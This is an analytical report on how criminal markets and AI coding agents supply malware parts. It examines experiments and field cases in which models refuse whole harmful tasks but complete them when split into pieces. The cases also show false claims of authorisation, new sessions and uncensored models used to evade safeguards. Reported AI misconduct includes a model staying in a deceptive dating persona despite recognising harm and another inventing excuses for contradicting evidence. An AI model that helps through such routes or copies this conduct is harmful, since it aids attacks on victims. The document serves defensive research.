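Ransomware criminals avoid much of this difficulty by selling complete packages. Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and a steady increase in attacks. It groups the gangs by how they treat outsiders.

Public affiliate programmes let almost anyone sign up. Besides the malware, a programme may provide tools for spreading it and monitoring victims, a website for publishing stolen data, help with negotiating the ransom and a way to launder the proceeds. The operators take a percentage of each ransom. Semi-closed programmes offer similar services, but their core members pick affiliates for skill and trustworthiness. Members of closed groups have usually worked together for years. They write their own malware, run much of their own equipment and carry out the attacks themselves.

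The entry price can be very low. In September 2025, LockBit, a brand that police disrupted in 2024, was selling access to a new version for about $500. Phobos, another programme, let affiliates customise an attack with little technical expertise. Europol also finds that leaked ransomware code, affiliate platforms and "AI-powered code-assembly tools" make it easy for operators to change course. Europol lists these together, so its assessment doesn't show how much the AI tools contribute.

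The division of the ransom suggests that capable attackers are scarcer than good ransomware. Affiliates of Qilin, a leading brand in 2025, keep 80% to 85% of each payment, one of the highest shares on the market. The people who break into the victim's network and carry out the attack therefore earn at least four times as much from it as the people who supply the software and related services. Scarcity may not fully explain the split, because operators collect from many affiliates at once and compete with rival brands for them, and affiliates may have other costs, such as buying access to the victim.

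Software has also become less central to ransomware, and an encryption routine is now a small part of what a gang needs. Companies are better prepared to recover from locked files, so gangs rely more on threatening to publish stolen data. Storing that data and running a leak site takes considerable resources, which Europol gives as the reason criminals turn to affiliate platforms.

### FIN7: recruits who were told the work was legitimate

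The closest human precedent for an unwitting contributor comes from FIN7, a criminal group that stole payment card details from restaurants, hotels and casinos. In the United States alone, the group took more than 15 million card records from over 6,500 payment terminals at more than 3,600 business locations, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Fedir Oleksiyovych Hladyr*.

FIN7 posed as a security-testing company called Combi Security, which had a website but no legitimate customers. CyberScoop, citing a court filing, reported that the group had more than 70 members in separate departments and teams, one of which developed malware. The disguise suited the work because honest security testers also look for weaknesses in other people's networks, but with the owners' permission.

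Fedir Hladyr joined through Combi and became FIN7's systems administrator. According to the US Department of Justice's summary of his plea agreement, he admitted that he quickly realised the company was part of a criminal enterprise. Much of his work would have looked ordinary if described one task at a time. Sophos, a security company, reports that he gave dozens of members access to chat systems and project-tracking software. He also gave them access to the servers that controlled infected computers, which is much harder to explain as ordinary work.

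According to the plea agreement, Hladyr never saw any contracts under which clients had hired Combi to test their systems, or any reports or recommendations from Combi to those clients. An employee of a real testing company would have seen both. Their absence was part of what exposed Combi, and Hladyr could notice it only because he saw much of the business over time.

The other defendants had even less reason to believe the story. Andrii Kolpakov supervised a small team of hackers and trained recruits, according to a prosecutors' memorandum quoted by The Record. Denys Iarmak used the group's project-tracking software, where members opened a file on each victim, recorded their progress and uploaded stolen data. *Pentester for FIN7 sentenced for scheme that compromised tens of millions* (2022) reports that he earned far more than comparable lawful work in Ukraine would have paid. He and other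 members carried on even though they knew that the police had arrested some of their colleagues.

These men were important enough to prosecute, and prosecutors had to establish that they knew what they were doing. Their cases therefore cannot show how many junior recruits believed Combi's cover story, or for how long. The cases show that a cover story can bring a skilled person into a criminal group, and that the person may stop believing it soon after starting the work.

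A model that receives isolated requests is less able than Hladyr was to work out what the code is for. It can't notice that a client never appears, because it wouldn't expect to see one when asked for a single function. A coding agent that works on the same project for weeks might notice, if the software around it preserves enough of the history. Hladyr worked out the truth and stayed, and good pay gave his colleagues a reason to do the same. But a model has no salary to lose by stopping, so developers can at least try to train it to stop once the evidence is clear.

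### How the law treats people who supply parts

Criminal law has faced the same ambiguity. The main international agreement on cybercrime is the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention. Article 6 requires member countries to make it a crime to produce, sell, obtain or distribute certain tools for breaking into computers, intercepting data, or damaging data and systems. It also covers passwords and access codes.

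The offence applies only if the tool is "designed or adapted primarily" for committing one of those crimes and the supplier intends someone to use it for one. The drafters considered covering only tools with no lawful use, but thought this would make the offence almost impossible to prove. They also rejected covering every tool a criminal might use. They chose the word "primarily" as a compromise and expected it to exclude most dual-use tools. Article 6 also states that it imposes no liability where the purpose is not criminal, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

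An ordinary encryption routine does not meet the first condition, whoever writes it. A finished ransomware program normally would, and the case would then depend on what the supplier intended. Someone who wrote such a program to test a company's defences, with the company's permission, would not commit an offence under Article 6. A per-request filter can find some evidence of what the code is for, but it usually has very little evidence of the supplier's intent.

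The Scan4you case shows how courts can establish a supplier's purpose. Scan4you was an online service that told customers whether antivirus products would recognise a file as malicious. Lawful services offer similar scans but share suspicious files with antivirus companies, which use them to improve their products. Scan4you's operators promised customers that they would not share files, and they advertised to criminals. In 2018 a federal jury in Virginia convicted one operator, Ruslans Bondars, of conspiracy and of aiding computer intrusion, and a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. A second operator, Jurijs Martisevs, had pleaded guilty.

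One customer had used Scan4you to test malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from an American retailer. The prosecution of Bondars depended on his having knowingly served people who committed such crimes. He could be guilty without having planned that theft or broken into anyone's computer. The evidence that he knew came much more from how he ran the business and whom he sought as customers than from the scanning itself.

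A company that sells a general-purpose coding agent, by contrast, serves mostly honest customers and tries to exclude the others. Without the intent that Article 6 requires, supplying an innocent-looking function to a criminal would ordinarily not be an offence under that article. The law leaves some unwitting help unpunished to avoid interfering with ordinary trade, but it punishes suppliers who knew. Courts can judge this after the event, using witnesses, messages and financial records, whereas a model has to decide within seconds without any of this evidence.

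### What happens when police attack shared services

When many criminals rely on the same supplier, removing that supplier can hurt all of them at once. Thomas and colleagues therefore urge defenders to spend less effort protecting each potential victim and more disrupting the business relationships the trade depends on. This works less well when criminals can easily replace what they lose.

The spam trade around 2010 provides an unusually clear comparison. Test purchases from shops that advertised through spam showed that sellers could replace a web address for under a dollar and choose from thousands of hosting companies. But the 76 purchases with traceable payments went through only 13 banks. Assuming that shops in the same sales programme used the same bank, three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods in the sample. A new account took days or weeks to arrange, and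 few banks would knowingly accept such customers. Four months later, many sales programmes were still using the same banks. Several others had switched to another bank in the same small group, and three large ones had moved to the only new bank that appeared.

Operation Endgame, which Europol coordinates, applies this reasoning to malware. In 2025 it disrupted Smokeloader, the kind of pay-per-install service that researchers had infiltrated 15 years earlier. In May it dismantled seven types of malware used to gain a first foothold in a network. Police took down around 300 servers and 650 web domains, and courts issued arrest warrants for 20 people. In November the operation turned to programs that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control, and took down or disrupted more than 1,000 servers. The infrastructure behind these programs included hundreds of thousands of infected computers,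 which held millions of stolen login details.

These figures count equipment and suspects, so they don't measure whether fewer people became victims. Ransomware attacks rose over the same year, though they might have risen faster without the operation. Other operations have had mixed results. Phobos and a gang that relied on it, 8Base, declined after four arrests, and LockBit has struggled to recover since 2024. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic, lost more than 100 servers in July 2025 but was soon active again. After police closed the drug market Archetyp in June 2025, two other large markets soon shut down. But a new one opened in July with almost 42,000 listings and had nearly 64,000 by the end of November.

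Research on exploit kits had already found that defenders could not stop attacks through speed alone. The web domains in Grier and colleagues' data stayed in use for a median of only 2.5 hours, yet thousands of people still reached the malicious pages. Attackers could replace domains so quickly that losing one made little difference.

Coding agents could weaken this strategy. A criminal who can get a part from a model depends less on the specialist services that police are trying to remove. Europol already finds closed ransomware groups harder to identify because they buy less from other criminals and so leave fewer traces in the data that police seize. If coding agents let small groups work the same way, investigators would lose some of their best evidence.

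The AI provider would then become a shared supplier itself, with good reasons to cooperate with the police. Whether it could be as effective a point of control as the banks were depends on what alternatives criminals have. Europol describes a trade in language models that criminals have built or adapted to work without safeguards. To the extent that those models can do the job, a criminal banned by one provider can switch to them.

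### Which skills are scarce

A model that refuses to write malware parts prevents little if those parts are already for sale, and the evidence supports this for standard parts. Infections cost cents apiece in 2010, ransomware code has leaked repeatedly, and an affiliate programme will supply a complete package to almost anyone. For someone who can use these sources, getting one more part from a model adds almost no ability to cause harm.

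It supports the conclusion less well for newcomers and for unusual parts. A newcomer has to find a market, avoid being cheated and, in the better markets, convince other criminals that they are genuine. Someone using a model has to do none of this and can easily test its answers. Anonymous markets are worst at supplying customised parts, and coding agents are designed to write code to a particular specification. A refusal may therefore matter most for parts too specific to have a market, provided the request contains enough information for the model to recognise them.

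The other half of the argument is that an agent matters more if it does the work that criminals find hard. In an invented example, a newcomer has a 90% chance of getting the necessary parts, a 20% chance of making them work together against a real victim, and a 50% chance of collecting the money safely. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is 9%. Making every part freely available raises it only to 10%. Raising the chance of making the parts work together from 20% to 60% instead triples the chance of success from 9% to 27%.

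Several findings suggest that this middle step is difficult. Exploit-kit sellers found customers for an increasingly complete service, and ransomware platforms compete to offer everything in one place. Van Wegberg and colleagues found that parts sales on the marketplaces they studied grew less than expected given the cheap components available, and took this as a sign that criminals still had trouble outsourcing important steps. None of these findings measures skill directly. Cases of people misusing coding agents are a better test of how much a lack of skill holds offenders back.

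However, "joining" covers two kinds of work. The first is combining pieces of code into a working program, which ransomware platforms already do for their affiliates. An agent that did only this would add little in ransomware, though it could add more in crimes for which nobody sells a package. The second is using the program against a particular organisation, which means finding a way in, working out what is valuable and reacting when something fails. The affiliates' large share of the ransom suggests that this second skill is scarcer.

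The distinction is partly reassuring for piecewise assembly. Someone who wants an agent to carry out the attack must usually let it see the victim's network and the results of its commands. The most valuable help therefore tends to produce the most evidence, as long as it happens in one session or the provider can link the sessions. The user may still describe the work as an authorised test, as FIN7 did, and the agent would then need a way to check that.

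Criminals also have to turn their proceeds into spendable money, and better code does little to make that easier. Cryptomixer, a service that hid the origin of cryptocurrency payments, gives some idea of the demand for help. It had handled more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin by the time police closed it in November 2025. But the need to launder money does not stop spies or saboteurs who aren't seeking payment, and Europol reports that actors working for states increasingly use the same criminal services.

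## Experiments: how models respond when a harmful task arrives in pieces

Research on criminal markets shows what people can get without an AI model. To find out what a model adds, researchers run controlled tests in which they give it a harmful task both whole and in pieces, then compare how often it refuses and how often the task succeeds. The more informative tests also measure what a weak, unguarded model achieves alone, as a baseline for misuse uplift.

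### A strong model and a weak one together

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024; presented at ICML 2025), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested whether two models could do together what neither would do alone. A strong model received only harmless requests, and a weak model did the part that the strong one would have refused. The strong models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, from 2024, and the weak models were five freely downloadable ones, including Meta's Llama 2, from 2023.

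In the main experiment, the goal was a program that did its stated job but contained a deliberate security flaw. The test had 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, making 300 cases. A case counted as a success only if GPT-4 judged that the program worked and had the flaw.

Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded in 43% of cases, while Llama alone succeeded in 2% and Opus alone in none. Dividing the task but giving every part to the same model barely helped, raising Llama's rate to 3.3% and leaving Opus's at zero. The combination worked better because Opus was more skilled and Llama was less likely to refuse.

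| Weak model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 42.7% | 40.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

The last column shows the misuse uplift, and the often-quoted 43% comes from the pair with the largest uplift. Mixtral did best alone but gained only six points from Opus, which could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues expect combinations to become more dangerous as both kinds of model improve, though the strong model can add less when the weak one is better.

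A second experiment used tasks closer to malware: 130 hacking tasks that each called for a single script. The weak model also had to decide what to ask the strong one. Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Opus's help, and Mistral 7B's rose from 2.3% to 5.4%. Opus alone scored 1.5%. These rates are much lower than in the first experiment, perhaps because the tasks were harder or because no person had planned how to divide them.

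GPT-4 judged the programs by reading them, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help. The researchers argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for grading errors to explain. This is fairly convincing, because GPT-4 passed only 2% of the programs that Llama wrote alone, so it was not approving bad code at random. It could still have been too lenient with the more polished programs that Opus helped write.

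### Malicious requests spread over a conversation

Opus had no way to connect the requests in those experiments. Connecting them should be easier within one conversation. Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025), in *MoCHA*, tested this with about 10,000 malicious coding prompts in 13 categories, such as ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a person types). About a third of the prompts spread one malicious goal over several messages. The rest were single messages, most with a jailbreak added.

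The models were mostly from 2024 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Average refusal rates ranged from 13.0% to 54.5% for commercial models and from 2.5% to 49.0% for open ones. Models refused much less often when the request was spread over a conversation. The refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 54 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model.

Dividing the task was only one cause of these drops, because the conversations also used jailbreak techniques. Many conversations became openly malicious towards the end, and the models often kept helping after the purpose had become fairly clear. They were therefore failing at something easier than recognising harmful intent across individually harmless requests. The test also counted refusals without checking whether the answers could be combined into a working program.

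Zhou and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with extra training on their own prompts. They used LoRA, which takes less compute than full training because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Across nine open models, the average refusal rate on their test prompts rose by about 25 percentage points. The best result came from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which went from 49.0% to 79.8%. The training also helped with logic bombs, a type of malware that stays dormant until some condition is met, even though the team had left them out of the training data. The same model's refusal rate on logic bomb prompts rose from 38% to 71%.

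Refusals rose by an average of 19.7 points across four outside datasets. The paper's headline figure of 32.4 points is the gain on one of them. The smallest gain was 2 points, on a dataset where the models already refused almost everything. All four datasets consist of single messages, so the results show that the training made models better at refusing open requests for malware, but not that it helped them refuse requests split into pieces.

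Retraining did little harm to ordinary coding. Average scores on standard programming tests fell by 0.5 to 3.9 points for eight of the nine models and rose by 3.3 for the ninth. These tests consist of short general problems, so they don't measure how often a retrained model refuses honest security work. Such refusals could easily do more harm than the lower scores, as those in the cyber-defence competition described earlier suggest.

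Zhou and colleagues also tried adding a safety instruction to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. This raised one model's refusal rate by 14.2 points but made little difference to several others, and two refused less often.

### Agents that refuse the whole task but do the parts

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for coding agents. Its test set, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company with databases, messaging, shared files and a code store. The paper tests seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, a large model with downloadable weights.

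Each agent received every task both as a single instruction and as a series of parts, six on average. The researchers sent the parts one at a time and cleared the conversation after each, as if each part had come from a different account. Only the agent's changes to the company's systems carried over from one part to the next.

| Result | Whole task | Divided task |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
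| Refusal rate, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Complete success, six agents | 2.8% at most | 42.7–68.3% |
| Complete success, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A divided task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its parts. With six parts and independent refusals, the six agents' task refusal rates imply that they refused about 1% to 3% of individual parts. Three safety filters, which read each part on its own, flagged about 3%. In a sample of 150 parts, human labels matched the filters' at least 94% of the time.

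These results support part of the indistinguishability argument, since harmful tasks could evidently be split into parts that neither filters nor agents rejected. The argument also requires that honest users send the same requests, which the experiment did not test. Splitting the tasks also involved some concealment, so the results do not isolate the effect of splitting.

Avoiding refusals explains only part of the rise in success. Two of the agents accepted roughly a tenth of the whole tasks and completed none of them, yet they completed about 68% of the divided ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which seldom refused, also improved, from about 21% of the whole tasks it accepted to 33% of the divided ones. Dividing a task seems to make it easier to carry out because someone has already done the planning.

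In this experiment, a language model did that planning, which weakens the argument that piecewise assembly needs an expert to specify the parts. But the planning model received a description of the company's systems, which an outside attacker would usually have to discover.

The scoring was stronger than in the earlier studies. Three-quarters of the checks tested fixed conditions, such as whether a particular file had been uploaded. GPT-4o judged the rest, and a researcher who reviewed 150 of its verdicts agreed with 91% of them. When a divided attack failed, it was usually because the agent had made a mistake, and refusals accounted for 3% to 32% of failures, depending on the agent.

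GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided attacks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the agents' records and attribute the difference to the larger models overthinking, so it is not evidence that those models had better safeguards.

DecompBench provides more evidence about agents in general than about malware. Only five of the 101 hand-written templates behind its tasks concern malicious code, and nearly half the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. The attacker also already has an agent that can use the company's systems, so the attacker's position is closer to that of a dishonest employee than to that of someone writing malware at home.

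### Security flaws built through routine work

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) provides newer evidence about code itself. It assumes an attacker who can assign work to a company's coding agent and wants to plant a security flaw in the company's software. The test has 199 sequences of three routine-looking work requests for web applications, and the flaw exists only once the agent has carried out all three. The researchers scored each result without an AI judge, by starting the finished application and running an automated attack on it.

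Nine coding agents received each request in a fresh session. They produced exploitable software at rates ranging from 53.3% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 to 85.9% for GPT-5.3. The agents refused only twice in all these runs.

The researchers also asked four of the agents for the same flaws directly. The two Claude models produced a flaw at most 1.9% of the time, and the two GPT models did so 9.3% and 20.4% of the time. Claude mostly refused and the GPT models mostly wrote a secure version of the code instead, but dividing the work got around both responses.

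Steinberg and Gal then repeated the test in one continuous session, so that the agent had access to all three requests. If the agents had failed only because they lacked access to the earlier requests, this should have fixed the problem. GPT-5.3's rate fell by 22.6 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 15.4 and Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.4. GPT-5.4's fell by only 2, and the rates for the Gemini and Kimi agents barely changed.

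The paper reports that memory closed about half the gap between divided and direct requests, but its figures for individual agents imply less. Among the four agents that received both kinds of request, memory closed from about 4% of the gap for GPT-5.4 to 35% for GPT-5.3.

This is a concern for session-level defences, because the agents had the whole conversation available and still did not notice where it was leading, although nobody had asked them to look for a pattern. Separate AI reviewers that read the combined changes as they would in a normal code review approved an average of 24.8% of the exploitable ones. When five reviewers were told to think like an attacker, their approval rates fell to between 3.0% and 17.6%. The combined code therefore usually contained enough evidence for a reviewer looking for a flaw to find it.

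The success rates apply only to sequences that the researchers selected because they read like normal work and led to a working attack. About half the candidates were rejected. A security flaw also differs from malware such as ransomware, which requires code that does harm rather than code that fails to prevent it. Honest programmers often create security flaws by accident, so an agent that produces one may have been careless.

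### How few tests cover divided requests

Most research on malicious code does not test how models respond when a harmful task is split into pieces. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public sets of malicious-code requests. Ten contain only single-message requests, MoCHA splits requests across a conversation, and RedCode and JAWS-Bench evaluate whole agent runs. None tests a split request in an agent run. MoCHA also uses jailbreaks, so none of the thirteen tests splitting on its own.

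DecompBench and MOSAIC-Bench partly fill this gap, but the review includes neither. Its main search ended in early May 2026, and its rules exclude tests of security flaws in ordinary code.

Young and Moody also warn against comparing refusal rates from different prompt sets, because the sets differ in wording, malware categories and how answers are labelled. In an unpublished test, they found that refusal rates also depend on the kind of output requested. Thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but were less likely to refuse matching requests for code, with a gap of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

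That makes general safety tests a poor guide to code. For example, Conley and Chang (2026) report Cisco's test of 15 commercial models in *Proprietary Problems*. Attacks that continued over several messages succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% with several, but three Amazon models were more resistant to the longer attacks. These results support testing whole conversations. However, the test mixes several tactics, including role-play and gradual escalation, so it can't show how much difference dividing a task makes, and it mostly concerns harms other than malicious code.

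### From test results to working malware

A model that agrees to help may not produce working code. According to Young and Moody's summary of JAWS-Bench, coding agents complied with an average of 61% of malicious requests given as text, but only 27% of the attacks ran from start to finish. A test that counts only refusals, as MoCHA does, could therefore make models look much more useful to criminals than they are.

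Even the tests that check results mostly don't measure whether separate pieces can be joined. In DecompBench, each part acts on the same company systems. In MOSAIC-Bench, the agent adds each change to a single project, so the pieces are already together. Only Jones and colleagues left the final step to a weaker model, and none of their combinations produced the intended code more than half the time, even with GPT-4 as the judge. None of these four studies tested whether people without programming skills could collect parts from a guarded model and build working malware from them, which would be the most direct measure of what piecewise assembly adds.

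Brown and colleagues require that a weak model fail the test tasks. DecompBench meets this condition with a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, which accepted every whole task but completed none. However, DecompBench did not test this model on the divided tasks, which are easier, and much better downloadable models existed by 2026.

One of them, GLM-5.3, was in the same experiment, among the six agents that completed between 42.7% and 68.3% of divided tasks. An attacker who could run it privately would therefore gain at most 25.6 percentage points on these tasks by using a commercial agent instead, and possibly nothing. But running such a large model takes expensive hardware, and an attacker without it could gain considerably more from a commercial agent.

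AI judges add further uncertainty. MalwareBench, another of the thirteen sets in the review, compared AI verdicts with human experts' verdicts on 300 answers. GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80% of the time, and two other models agreed less than 70% of the time. None of the thirteen sets reports a standard measure of how well independent human raters agree on what counts as a refusal. Judging errors as large as those in MalwareBench could easily change the order of two similar models, but they could not produce a fall in refusals from around 90% to around 10%. MOSAIC-Bench also found a similarly large effect without an AI judge.

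None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so the exact rates may be out of date. The results show no clear trend from older to newer models. In MOSAIC-Bench, GPT-5.4 produced fewer exploitable programs than GPT-5.3, but newer models did not consistently do better across all nine agents. The overall pattern has nevertheless lasted from Claude 3 to Claude Opus 5, while models became far more capable and far better at refusing openly harmful tasks.

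Future models may improve most at recognising a pattern within one session, where the evidence is available but current agents often miss it. Greater ability does not help when harmless-looking parts arrive in separate sessions. It could even help more attacks succeed, since most failed attacks in DecompBench failed because the agent made mistakes, and better agents will make fewer mistakes.

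## Field reports: what people misusing coding agents have done

In the experiments, researchers controlled the tasks and knew what each one was for. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers at Cisco have also published accounts of real misuse. These accounts have no control groups and include few refusal rates, but they describe what offenders chose to do on their own.

### A malware developer who asked for building blocks

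OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes the most direct public example of malware built piece by piece. A Russian-speaking operator used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware, including programs for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious content, such as a keylogger, so the operator mostly asked for "building-block code", which ChatGPT supplied. The operator then probably assembled this code into malicious tools elsewhere.

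OpenAI inferred that last step. It could read the conversations, but it could not check what happened outside its platform, and ChatGPT did not run any of the operator's tools. Two facts support the inference: the operator kept returning to the same code across conversations, as someone developing a product would, and evidence of the work appeared in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminal groups.

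Some of the code the operator obtained had fewer honest uses than an encryption routine, such as code that made programs harder for security software to recognise. OpenAI notes that such code is not malicious in itself, and some legitimate developers disguise their code to deter copying. Still, it is one of the few parts that a provider could refuse without greatly inconveniencing honest users.

OpenAI found no evidence that the operator gained any capability that public sources could not have provided. This does not establish that misuse uplift was zero, because adapting and debugging public code takes time. Many of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging, which suggests that the operator was a skilled programmer who wanted to work faster. Brown and colleagues' formula would not measure gains in speed, because it counts only completed tasks.

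The case study does not explain how OpenAI first noticed the accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the OpenAI report that includes the case, says the company looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges, because a "meaningful share" of malicious activity involves requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as modifying code.

Two other cases in OpenAI's report show what can be learned by looking beyond a single account's requests. In the first, a group of Korean-language accounts asked for help with malware, and many of their requests were dual-use. Each account seems to have kept to one kind of task, but many were active during the same short periods, which suggests that they belonged together. In the second, someone had registered at least one Chinese-language account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages,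 which the requests alone could not have revealed.

OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes an earlier group of Russian-speaking malware developers. According to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT*, they used each account for one conversation, which made small improvements. A provider that judged each account separately would have had only that conversation to examine.

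### Divided work in Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), contains a similar case, in which an Iranian user built phishing pages and spyware aimed at people in Iran. The user worked through free accounts registered under 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. But the user also split projects into individually benign web-development requests, and Anthropic admits that its safeguards were less consistent when the user spread pieces of the work over later, smaller sessions.

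This case is the closest field counterpart to DecompBench, in which most agents refused around nine in ten tasks when given them whole, but far fewer when the tasks were divided into smaller requests. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided requests, so the size of the effect can't be compared with the benchmark's. The finished software included a keylogger, which is hard to explain as web development, so the safeguards may have missed some requests that were suspicious on their own.

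Some of those misses could be due to users asking repeatedly. Even if each openly malicious request had an independent 90% chance of refusal, a user who made ten of them would get at least one answer about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Another case in the report involved 16 accounts that Anthropic linked to Iranian security agencies. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people and write propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software, which served the same purpose less openly. The users shipped at least one tool, a browser extension that collected people's identities from social networks.

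Sometimes even a whole session is not enough to reveal misuse. A group in Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic found that the group had split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the group's full intent. The safeguards blocked many requests but not all, and the group later test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. A defence that examines each session separately would face the same difficulty with malware.

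In one fraud case, a Chinese company ran dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, most of whom had no way to tell they were talking to a machine. Anthropic reports that neither the deception nor the payment scheme was visible within any exchange. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude did identify harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness. It stayed in character anyway, so better information would not have been enough to make it stop in those conversations.

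Anthropic described two biology cases in which researchers redesigned toxins that could be used in medicine or to do harm. It concluded that a classifier cannot allow the benefits and prevent the harm when nobody can reliably identify the user's intent. This is the indistinguishability argument, based here on actual cases, and it led the company to favour access programmes for verified users.

### An espionage campaign split into routine tasks

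Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the most disputed case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

The attackers' software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and passed them to Claude without stating their wider purpose. The attackers also posed as employees of a security company that was testing its clients' defences. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key", so the campaign seems to have depended at least as much on a false claim of authorisation as on dividing the work.

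This case also differed from piecewise assembly because the pieces were mostly actions inside other people's networks, carried out with existing open-source tools. The Russian-speaking operator, by contrast, had collected parts of new programs. Claude harvested passwords and sorted stolen data, so its later tasks contained plenty of evidence that someone was breaking into a network, but they did not reliably show whether the network's owner had agreed to it.

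Anthropic does not report which requests Claude refused, but it says the activity was so sustained that it eventually triggered an alarm. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the campaign and banned accounts as they found them. At the campaign's peak, Claude handled thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's shorter public summary first gave the rate as thousands per second, an error the company corrected the next day. Detecting such a busy campaign is weak evidence that Anthropic would detect a small one.

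Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic could not see what the attackers did with other models.

Outside experts were sceptical. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler asked why models would work as attackers wanted 90% of the time when other users met so much resistance. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers were not inventing anything new. The article also questioned the value of automation that produced so few successful break-ins.

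Threat reports normally include technical traces that other organisations can search for in their own networks. Anthropic had published none, and The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported another complaint, that outsiders could therefore verify very little. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

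These critics mainly disputed how new, autonomous and important the campaign was. None gave a reason to doubt that the attackers had divided the tasks, and Ars Technica repeated that part of the account without objection. But outsiders cannot check how much dividing the tasks helped, or whether the false story would have worked alone, because they do not have the logs.

### Prompt logs that offenders left exposed

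Coding agents often save their conversations on the user's computer. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published evidence from the saved conversations of people who had misused these agents. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the offenders had accidentally exposed the files online. The files came from several companies' tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Researchers could use them to study misuse whether or not a provider had noticed it, often along with the resulting software.

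Cisco Talos found that safeguards offered little protection. One of the most common ways to bypass them was to claim ownership of the equipment or permission to attack it, and models often accepted these claims without proof. Splitting risky work across sessions and files also worked. Axios adds that some users opened a new session partway through a task. In one operation, agents handled innocuous-looking requests without the full context.

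*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions splitting in its headline, but Talos had listed it as one of several methods and had not counted how often people used each. Someone who can get a whole tool by claiming to have permission has little reason to ask for it in pieces. If providers start to check such claims properly, piecewise assembly may become more common.

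One log shows that a false claim may need little support to change a model's judgement. The user was sending bulk email to addresses that seemed to come from unrelated companies. When the user asked about the law, the model correctly identified the problem and called the plan close to phishing. The user then claimed that the addresses belonged to former members of the user's own site. The model reversed its judgement and invented an innocent explanation for the evidence that contradicted the claim. As in MOSAIC-Bench, having the relevant information in the session did not ensure that the model judged the request correctly.

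In another log, a user with little understanding of programming asked for software to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test the protection on home networks. The model asked some questions and then built the basic tool. Later messages suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then objected repeatedly and with increasing force, but the user already had working software.

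The model had changed its assessment as evidence accumulated, as intent tracking is supposed to ensure. But a user keeps any code they received before a refusal. The refusal still had some value here because this user relied on the model for repairs and improvements and had to keep arguing to get them, whereas a competent programmer could have continued alone.

Refusals were less effective against a Spanish-speaking user who was looking for weaknesses in apps that run inside Telegram. The first model resisted, and the user spent a long time trying to persuade it. The user then switched to an uncensored model, which was good enough to do the work quickly. In at least one case, the resulting agent copied an app's database, including records of more than 1,300 users.

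### Skill and the work of assembly

Cisco Talos concluded that users' existing skill largely determined what they could achieve. Novices could produce malicious tools that technically worked, but struggled to improve or update them. Experts built far more effective systems.

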